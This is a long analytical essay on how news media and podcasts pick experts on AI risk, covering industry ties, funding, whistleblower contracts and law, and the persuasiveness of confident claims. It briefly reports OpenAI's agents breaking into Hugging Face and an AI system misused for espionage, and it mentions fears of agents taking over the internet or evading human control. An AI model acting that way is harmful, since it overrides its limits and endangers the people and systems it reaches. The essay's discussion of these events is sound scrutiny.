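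Earlier media appearances may matter more than any of these. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suspect that one of the most important reasons a journalist picks an expert is that another journalist already has. Some reporters don't contact the expert at all. One from a UK tabloid told Brennen and colleagues about rewriting quotes from other people's articles, and admitted that this was close to stealing. Readers can easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Hinton's 10% figure reached readers in India and China through several outlets, all reporting the same BBC interview.

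### Whether the chosen experts know the subject

Older research suggests that journalists often quote scientists on subjects outside their expertise. A 1981 analysis of American news coverage of marijuana, reviewed by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, found that 69% of the quoted scientists had never been cited on the subject in a scientific journal. Most had never done any research on it. In a 1987 study, 61% of scientists had given interviews on topics with little or no connection to their own research. Journalists often invite comment from the people Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgment on fields where they lack competence.

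Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues compared German coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic with coverage of earlier pandemics and found that journalists favoured scientists with high expertise. The scientists in the COVID-19 coverage were also more reputable on average and more varied than those in the earlier coverage. But scientists took up less of the COVID-19 coverage, and members of the government dominated it.

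Scientific standing seems to have mattered less in the Italian press. Neresini and colleagues took the 25 scientists mentioned most in eight leading newspapers' articles on COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They compared each scientist's share of the coverage with their h-index, a measure of output and citations (a scientist has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each). The correlation was 0.06, or almost none. Anthony Fauci, who ran the American infectious-disease institute, had an h-index of 192, while Nino Cartabellotta, the eleventh most mentioned, had an h-index of 1. Public office helped much more. Silvio Brusaferro, a spokesman for the government's scientific committee on the pandemic, appeared in 14 articles in the 2010s and in 1,031 in 2020 and 2021.

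These findings are compatible, because the Italian comparison covers only people who were already media stars and can't show whether they knew more than the scientists nobody quoted. Reporters may be fairly good at keeping out people who know nothing about viruses but bad at ranking the rest.

Journalists find it harder to choose experts on AI risk than on virology. In 2020 a reporter who needed a virologist knew which university department to call, but AI risk has no such department. The desk that handles the story also matters. A German study of news about antibiotic resistance, influenza and Ebola found that science desks chose significantly more recognised experts than other desks did. AI stories often go to the business desk. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that researchers in Canada found the media there treat AI more as business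 news than as science.

### Why a quotation is enough

A reporter can check that Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10%, but not whether that estimate is right. The media scholar Matt Carlson, whose argument Time summarises, thinks journalists get round this by using quotations as a form of evidence. A newspaper that stated the figure on its own authority would have to defend it, but if it quotes Hinton, it only has to show that he said it. The source takes the blame if the claim turns out to be wrong, and the journalist doesn't have to decide between rival claims.

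This practice has some merit because a reporter who can't judge a claim at least tells readers who made it, and they can look into the speaker's record and interests. But the reporter has to describe the speaker in enough detail for readers to do so, and the label "AI expert" gives them almost no information.

Carlson also describes mutual legitimation, in which a source gains authority by appearing in a respected outlet and the outlet gains authority from having eminent sources. *Newsnight* seems more serious for having a Nobel laureate on the programme, and Hinton's estimate sounds weightier for having been on *Newsnight*, although nobody has checked the estimate. In *Journalistic Authority*, Carlson argues that authority exists between the person who claims it and the people who accept the claim, and is not something a person possesses. The same researcher, with the same knowledge, can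 therefore be an authority to one audience and a scaremonger to another.

Media coverage can even affect researchers' credentials. Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, points to research showing that studies covered in the *New York Times* collect more scientific citations than other studies of equal quality. A famous researcher's citation count may therefore be partly a result of that fame, which makes it a less reliable way to check whether the fame is deserved.

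Journalists also ask researchers different questions than they once did. Danish newspapers used researchers as sources seven times as often in 2001 as in 1961, and the researchers went from mainly discussing their own results to mainly commenting on politics and current events. So journalists ask an AI researcher less about an experiment and more about whether governments should halt development.

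### The most cited and the most mentioned

Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford made the most detailed count of which AI academics get into the news. In September 2019 they searched Google Scholar for people with academic email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks among their subjects. They took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, later dropping one British scholar whose data were unreliable. They counted the articles in 34 British and 80 American outlets, going back to 1980, that mentioned each person alongside AI-related terms.

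A handful of people got most of the attention, and they were not the ones whom other researchers cited most.

| Group | UK: share of news mentions | UK: share of citations | US: share of news mentions | US: share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70.0% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Employed in industry (20 in UK, 29 in US) | 56.6% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 19.3% |
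| Never mentioned (92 in UK, 84 in US) | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 52.1% |

Across the two countries, the 16% of scholars who had paid jobs with a for-profit company received 64.8% of the news mentions but 18.3% of the citations. Only twelve people had more than 30 mentions. Nine of them had strong ties to industry, and two were philosophers.

Brennen and colleagues also built a statistical model that accounted for citations, length of career, gender and discipline. In that model, scholars with an industry job had on average 34.6 times as many mentions as other scholars in the UK, and 20.6 times as many in the US. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US, so the association is large but the exact multiples are very imprecise.

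The model showed no statistically significant relationship between citations and mentions, but citations may still make a difference. The British result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06, against 0.05), and everyone in the sample was already highly cited, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

It is also unclear whether an industry job brings researchers more press coverage. Companies have press offices that pitch stories to reporters, but they also hire academics who are already well known, so the publicity may come before the job. One journalist complained that every academic in the field ended up at DeepMind. Stories can also mention people without quoting them. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had an academic email address on his Google Scholar page, so a newspaper story about the company could count as a mention of an academic.

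The data end three years before ChatGPT came out, so they come from a time when AI got much less news coverage. They don't show what anyone said about catastrophe, and they cover only highly cited people with British or American academic addresses. The sample would have missed both Bengio, who works in Montreal, and Yudkowsky, who has no university post.

### Whom the *New York Times* calls an expert

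There is less evidence about the years since ChatGPT. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Tech Policy Press), analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. She counted the people mentioned or quoted, and looked at how reporters presented those from outside the industry. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, and the other 33% included everyone from government, universities and civil society. Of the people mentioned, 61% came from industry and about 3.5% from civil society organisations.

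Barakat noticed that several articles used "AI experts" for people in the industry, while one called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". The articles usually presented people from outside the companies as sceptics, whatever they said. Calling the professor an outsider makes some sense if the question is what a company's new model can do, but much less if it is about misuse or regulation, on which the professor may be the insider.

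Barakat doesn't say how many articles she read, and three months of one newspaper is a small sample. She works for The Maybe, a firm that encourages journalists to use more varied sources. An article about OpenAI also has to quote OpenAI, and quoting a company about its own plans doesn't mean treating it as an independent expert.

Industry sources can disagree about AI risk, so a large industry share does not mean that coverage is reassuring. In early 2024 the category would have included both LeCun, who still worked for Meta, and anyone at Anthropic who feared that AI might kill everyone. An earlier Reuters Institute study found that 33% of the sources in British coverage of AI in 2018 came from industry. Industry's share has not necessarily doubled since then, because the two studies covered different countries and used different counting methods.

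Larger recent studies have measured aspects of coverage other than who is quoted. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms described in 31,252 articles from 115 news sites in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the US, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects. If reporters choose experts to suit the subject, readers of these outlets probably encounter different experts too. Counts of who is quoted on extinction are hard to find for 2025 or 2026, so the idea that the same few names dominate that debate is plausible but untested.

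### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before developers refine its behaviour. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* (Indulge Express), he also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

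The *Wall Street Journal* interviewed him at the same time. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told the paper that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, though he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. His post had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Not every view on X means that someone read the post, but probably few statements about AI risk have spread as fast.

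Senior people in the industry then backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Huang admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

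The dispute is about Coxon himself, not any of this. Townhall (2026), a conservative site wary of AI regulation, collected the critics' questions.

Accounts differ on how long Coxon was at Anthropic. He told Axios that it was four months. A critic on X claims to have evidence that it was less than two, and points to a photograph from a conference in July. Coxon also says that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and that staff have to stay for six months. That is consistent with four months, but it is also his own account. Even four months is a short time, and most of his experience came from OpenAI, where he still holds equity.

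Critics also ask about his funding. Townhall reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. If that is right, he had the money before he had a job in AI. The money might have influenced him, or he might have applied because he was already worried about AI; he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school.

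The most serious allegation is that the resignation was part of a planned publicity campaign. According to Townhall, staff from three groups that campaign on AI risk reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. When Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered, "Not at all." But he also told reporters for the *Hindustan Times* profile that he had made up his mind alone and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he said. Whether the two answers conflict depends on what counts as working with someone. Sympathetic people probably knew about the announcement in advance, and the *Journal* probably did too, because newspapers need time to prepare an interview. Townhall offers no evidence that anybody paid for the announcement or told him what to say, and it accepts that its questions don't necessarily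 disprove his claims.

Coxon was an unlikely choice because he was little known and had barely any presence online. Otherwise he was just what reporters look for. He gave interviews to Axios and Fox by the next day, and he took a clear position in words that fitted into a headline. He also suited a story that journalists were already telling. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and on the day he resigned OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem, as RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* notes. An employee who resigns from the company with a reputation for caution also makes better news than an outsider with the same opinion. Once the *Journal* had published, he was well known too, and the following day *Newsnight* asked Hinton about human extinction.

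Journalists could quote Coxon as a witness to what people in two companies were saying to each other, even if they didn't consider him an expert on AI risk. He had not worked on alignment, and a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher". Reporters could check his account by asking his colleagues, and Hubinger confirmed part of it without being asked.

### Podcasts and social media

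The *Journal* could have turned Coxon down, but he didn't need anyone's approval to post on X. Early sharers, X's software and millions of strangers take the place of an editor in determining which posts spread, and nobody has to check whether the speaker knows the subject. Journalists then treat the size of the audience as news. Mills called the resignation "mega-viral", and the number of views became part of the reason for writing about it.

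On a podcast, the host usually chooses the guests, with no editor to object. In April 2025 the commentator Douglas Murray went on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, by his account the most popular podcast in the world, and asked Rogan why he so often invited self-appointed experts. Another guest, the comedian Dave Smith, accused Murray of being anti-democratic and said that outsiders like himself had been right about pandemic school closures when the experts had been wrong. Time, which describes the exchange, remarks that Murray is hardly a technocrat himself.

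Smith's argument has some force. A rule of quoting only people with credentials would have excluded Yudkowsky, whatever one thinks of his conclusions. But a few memorable cases don't show how often outsiders are right, or how often Nobel laureates are wrong.

In a two-hour podcast, unlike in a news story, a researcher has time to explain what his 10% risk estimate depends on and what would change his mind. But the host often can't tell whether the explanation is sound, and listeners may assume that a claim has been scrutinized because it was discussed at length.

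Editors can miss unreliable sources. Some "experts" featured prominently in British national newspapers turned out to have false credentials, to have supplied quotes written by AI, or not to exist. An independent writer can also be more open about selection than newspapers, which rarely explain why they call someone an expert. Scott Alexander had no editor when he listed researchers who took AI risk seriously on his blog, but he told readers what someone had to have done to be included.

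## How companies and funders shape who speaks

In the Reuters Institute's count, academics with company jobs got far more than their share of news mentions, which suggests that AI companies have a good deal of influence over what the public hears about AI risk. The companies exert much of that influence before any reporter calls, by choosing who speaks for them, reviewing what their other employees publish, and writing contracts that bind people after they leave.

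### Famous scientists and chief executives

A company that hires a famous scientist gets some of his reputation along with his research. Colleret and Gingras (2020) give several examples involving Bengio in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, a critical study of the province's AI boom. When Microsoft bought the language company Maluuba in 2017, one of its vice presidents announced that Bengio would advise Microsoft and called him one of the world's foremost experts in deep learning. Imagia, a medical AI firm he had helped create, said on its website that it had recruited its staff in close collaboration with him. Both companies were right about his standing as a scientist, but investors and customers could learn very little from it about whether the products would work.

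A novice who checks only a researcher's employer will overlook advisory posts and shares. In 2023 TRT World correctly described Bengio as the only one of the three Turing laureates who had not taken a job with a tech giant. But he had advised one, and Element AI, a company he cofounded in 2016, had raised money from Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and Tencent.

LeCun had the most visible post of the three, as Meta's chief AI scientist. When he dismissed the risk of extinction, his audience heard both a Turing laureate and a Meta executive. He does not seem to have been reciting company policy, because he said language models would not lead to human-level AI while Meta was spending heavily on them. But Meta chose to keep someone with his views on extinction in that job, and a company has no need to tell a person what to say if it picks someone whose sincere opinions suit it.

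Chief executives speak for their companies by default, so their statements are easier to compare with what the company needed at the time. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and told the Senate that he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was arguing that progress would be gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he said that it might be time to slow down. The last change could be a response to new evidence, since the break-in was alarming, or to bad publicity, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

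### Speaking from inside and after leaving

Employees at large companies usually need permission to talk to reporters. In companies that do research, managers may also review papers before publication, and Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 began with such a review. Managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it, saying the paper ignored relevant research. She set conditions for agreeing. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, while she says that it fired her. The paper came out the following year, and the dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had. But the dispute also showed Gebru's colleagues that they could lose their jobs over such a paper.

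Hinton said he retired from Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he said had acted responsibly. Employees can feel this restraint even if no manager orders it. Mitchell told reporters she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. That same week, Hinton said that until very recently he had thought the existential danger was a long way off, which explains why he had not warned about extinction earlier but does not address Mitchell's complaint about Gebru.

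Hinton also kept his shares in Cohere, an AI company. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in the report carried by TRT World that talk of language models causing an extinction-level event was harmful to practical policy. Hinton defended the investment by saying that language models have many helpful uses, for example in medicine. So at least in 2023, he stood to lose money if governments restricted the industry in response to his warnings.

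### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Willison (2024) quotes the main points. The ban was for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Getahun notes in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that the story followed the departures of Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him.

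Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him admitting that the provision should never have been in any document and saying that he had not known about it. But the threat could still deter former employees from talking to reporters, because they knew only that doing so might cost them most of their savings.

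On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). One former employee, quoted in *non disparagement canaries for openai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that he could now criticise OpenAI but was apparently still forbidden to say that he had ever been unable to do so. He had to write to the company's human resources department for permission to mention the earlier restriction.

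The open letter of 4 June 2024 came out of this dispute. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind argued that companies have information about their systems' dangers that outsiders cannot get. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked companies to make four commitments:

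- not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money the person has earned;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to let staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

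Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Seven gave their names, and six of those had already left the company they were writing about. All four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The whistleblowers said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from talking, so they could hardly be expected to give more. Still, without those details, readers could check only that thirteen people with inside knowledge were worried.

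### What the law protects now

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a law covering frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models with extraordinary amounts of computing power. It forbids them to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or to retaliate against them for doing so (Counsel Stack, 2025). If an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them even without the report.

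The employee can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The provision does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, such as a post on X like Jacob Coxon's. Legislators protected one group of employees when they speak to officials, but left companies to decide whether to honor the third commitment in the 2024 letter.

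The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several other limits. The protection for reports of catastrophic risk applies only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and a court may have to decide who qualifies. A narrow reading would exclude a researcher who, like Coxon, trained models. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from a weapon of mass destruction, a crime that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a system that evades human control. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a developer with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

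SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that legislators also cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. A company can therefore still use a non-disclosure agreement to silence the independent experts it invites to examine its system.

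SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it protects any employee who reports such a statement to the authorities. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which probably covers most executives' predictions about the distant future.

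Congress has not passed an equivalent national law. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current ones. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to rush it through in September. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers then, and many of them have promised closer oversight of AI companies.

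### Quebec's spokesmen

A researcher with a university post can still have interests of this kind. In September 2019 Colleret and Gingras mapped the people who ran Quebec's publicly funded AI organisations or advised governments on AI, and linked any two who sat on the same body. Of the 88 people in the network, Bengio was directly linked to 77, while the next best connected person had 43 links.

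Many of the people who advised the government on AI spending also ran the organisations that received the money. A committee set up by the Quebec government in 2017 recommended giving $80 million to Mila, the research institute that Bengio then directed. Six of the committee's members and observers held positions at Mila, including Bengio, who was an observer. The organisations he helped lead were due to control more than $550 million of public money, over half of what governments were putting into Quebec's AI research infrastructure. Quebec's pension fund and government also committed about $132 million to Element AI in 2019, when it had no product to sell. An American company bought it the following year for $230 million, far below its estimated value when they invested.

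Colleret and Gingras accept that none of this was legally a conflict of interest, because the relevant Canadian act applies only to public officials. Their method is also limited, because sharing a committee with someone doesn't mean influencing them. They were sceptical from the start about the promises made for AI. But the membership lists and budgets are public, so a reader who distrusts their tone can check most of the facts.

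Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, studied Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021, interviewed journalists, and found that the same people dominated the news. Bengio was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while the most frequently mentioned critic of AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than the person making it. The researchers concluded that computer scientists appear in the news both as experts and as "spokespeople for this network" of laboratories, companies and public funders, and that nobody holds them to account if their predictions fail.

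In those years the network's spokesmen were promoting AI. Bengio has since become one of its most prominent critics, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Signing looks like an act against his own interest, because a pause could have hurt the industry he had spent years building in Montreal. Dandurand and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that the letter also promoted "responsible AI" as the good alternative, although in the industry that phrase has so far meant vague, voluntary principles that nobody can enforce. Bengio now runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, with money from philanthropies concerned about AI risk. He has therefore had an interest in public enthusiasm for AI and, more recently, in public concern about it.

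### Donors and political campaigns

Much of the philanthropic money for work on AI risk comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations will do the most good. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by a critic of the movement, names three large donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. It says effective altruist donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into think tanks, research grants, scholarships and retreats. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

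Some of this money reaches journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Moskovitz's foundation, pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms and says that donors have no say in what the reporters write. It also publishes Transformer, which reported the cut in SB 53's protection for evaluators. That report is accurate, as the text of the law shows, but Tarbell's donors have presumably increased the number of articles on such subjects.

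The Freethink essay recommends that reporters who quote a warning about AI ask who is making it, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. These are good questions, but the essay applies them only to people who are worried about AI. It says that optimists "build" while pessimists try to stop them, and does not treat building AI as a financial interest.

The industry's political money is easier to recognise. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and according to McQue it supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want to regulate it. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that Anthropic is now leading an effort to match this spending.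 Groups on both sides also pay online influencers, whose followers may not realise that a campaign is involved.

The two kinds of money partly overlap. Moskovitz has both invested in Anthropic and paid for research on AI risk. Brockman funds opponents of regulation, while Altman, his colleague at OpenAI, calls for federal safety requirements.

Funders rarely have to change anyone's mind to affect a debate. A foundation that worries about extinction gives grants to researchers who already share that worry, and a venture capitalist backs candidates who already dislike regulation. All of them may be sincere, but the public then hears more from people whose views attract funding, and questioning each speaker's honesty won't reveal that imbalance.

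### Why executives say their own products are dangerous

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* quotes his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed with him. Executives rarely talk about their own industry this way, and people have offered three explanations.

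The simplest explanation for the executives' warnings is that they believe them. Some were worried before they had AI companies to promote. Musk said in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, the year before he helped to found OpenAI. Amodei cowrote a paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, and later left OpenAI because he thought it was not taking the dangers seriously enough. Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in public also supports this explanation, because people feigning concern would express more of it in public.

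Critics of Anthropic call its executives hypocrites for warning about AI risk while continuing to build AI. The executives can answer that if they stopped, less careful companies would take the lead. They may well believe this, but the belief is convenient because it lets them do what they would want to do anyway.

A second explanation is marketing, which is why LeCun advises people to ignore chief executives. Warning that a system might take over the internet makes it sound powerful. Frightening stories also attract readers. According to Freethink, a *Guardian* journalist said in 2023 that the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Such publicity could be valuable to Anthropic, which is heading for a stock market flotation.

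However, telling people that a product is dangerous also gives governments a reason to restrict it. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It lifted the controls at the end of the month. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the decision to impose them, but issuing such warnings would be a strange risk for a company that only wanted customers. Marketing also can't explain why Hinton, who has no AI product to sell, says much the same thing.

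The third explanation is regulatory capture. According to The Standard, Andreessen and his allies accuse people who warn about AI of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues that small companies could not afford to comply with safety rules. The charge is plausible in principle because a fixed cost hurts a small firm more than a large one.

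The rules under discussion do not fit very well with the claim that large AI companies support safety regulation to burden smaller competitors. In June 2026, two members of Congress released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would place its main safety duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies it would cover. They would have to pay for audits twice a year and could face fines of $1 million a day, while a start-up would have none of those duties. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on companies above the same revenue threshold.

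The capture theory is a stronger objection to the call for a slowdown. If the leading companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, each would face less competition from the others. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, so people discussing Amodei's plan have raised the possibility of an exemption. Altman says the companies can start on safety measures without waiting for one. A slowdown could still be right if the danger is real, even though it would also protect the leading companies from one another.

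President Trump rejected the warnings with a version of the capture argument. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. But if executives almost never ask for rules that would hurt them, an executive who does is giving unusually good evidence that he is worried, so Trump's argument works only if the proposed rules would not really hurt the companies.

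### LeCun's charge against Amodei

LeCun has made the capture argument about Anthropic in particular. In November 2025 the company reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model, Claude, to automate most of a spying campaign, and the US senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. He said they were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that governments would regulate away open models, which anyone can download and run.

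Some safety rules would be very hard for developers of open models to follow, because they can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, so it would benefit from such rules. That gives Anthropic a motive, but LeCun would have to find something wrong with the hacking report to show that it was dubious.

LeCun also had a motive of his own. He still worked for Meta, which had built its AI strategy around giving models away, so the rules he feared would have hurt his employer. Investors now have more reason to back his startup, AMI Labs, if they believe that language models are a dead end, and new regulation could add to its costs.

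LeCun's record is partly reassuring about whether his financial interests shape his views. Journalists were already quoting his doubts about AI risk in 2015, a decade before he founded AMI Labs, though he had worked for Facebook, now Meta, since 2013. His criticism of language models went against Meta's interests when he first made it. He also opposes a slowdown limited to the largest companies, even though it would probably help AMI Labs catch up with them. Similar evidence counts in Amodei's favour, since his concern about AI accidents is older than Anthropic and he has supported laws that would cost it money. The two men's motives therefore give a novice little reason to trust one over the other, and the novice still has to judge who is right.

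### How much a paid opinion is worth

A likelihood ratio shows how far a speaker's interests should reduce a listener's confidence in a warning. It is the probability of hearing the warning if the risk is high, divided by the probability of hearing it if the risk is low. If a company's staff would give the warning with probability 0.4 when the risk is high and 0.1 when it is low, the ratio is 4. If giving it also brings attention or grants, those probabilities might rise to 0.5 and 0.3, which would lower the ratio to about 1.7.

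The table applies this to a listener who initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high. The third row adds a contract that makes staff a quarter as likely to speak as they would be without it. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a warning if risk is high | Chance of a warning if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after silence |
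|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are free to speak and gain nothing | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 50% | 14% |
| Alarm pays | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 29% | 15% |
| A contract deters staff | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 | 50% | 19% |

A warning is much less informative when people are rewarded for sounding alarmed, but it should still make the listener somewhat more worried. It would be evidence of safety only if people were more likely to give it when the risk was low, and wanting money or attention doesn't normally have that effect.

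Contracts like OpenAI's mainly affect how much a listener can infer from staff silence. When staff are free to speak, their silence is mildly reassuring, and the listener's estimate of the risk falls from 20% to 14%. When a contract deters them from speaking, the estimate falls only to 19%. In practice, the contract might also make a warning more informative, if nobody would risk their equity to give one unless they were very worried.

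The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Jensen Huang sells chips to AI companies, so he would probably play down the danger whether it was large or small. If he had a 0.95 chance of doing so when the risk is low and a 0.8 chance when it is high, the ratio in favour of low risk would be about 1.2, and his reassurance should barely change a listener's mind.

These calculations apply when a listener has only the speaker's word. A speaker's interests don't affect whether an argument is valid or whether other people can replicate an experiment. Vox's report on the OpenAI agreements appeared in a section of the site inspired by effective altruism, and a reader in May 2024 could reasonably have wondered whether it was fair to the company. Within a week, Altman had admitted that the clause existed and OpenAI had begun releasing people from it, so readers no longer needed to consider the reporter's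 sympathies when judging whether the story was true.

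## How a platform makes overconfident claims persuasive

People usually hear a claim about AI risk before they know anything about the speaker's contract or shares. They immediately notice how sure the speaker sounds, how the presenter introduces him, and whether they have heard the claim before. None of these is strong evidence that the claim is true, and a platform can strengthen all three.

A claim is overconfident when the speaker states it with more certainty than their evidence or record supports. A reassuring claim can therefore be as overconfident as an alarming one. By contrast, a well-calibrated speaker is right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure.

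### Why confidence sounds like knowledge

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how much the students thought he knew. In the third, it also affected how many stocks they thought he had predicted correctly. The confidence heuristic is the shortcut of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

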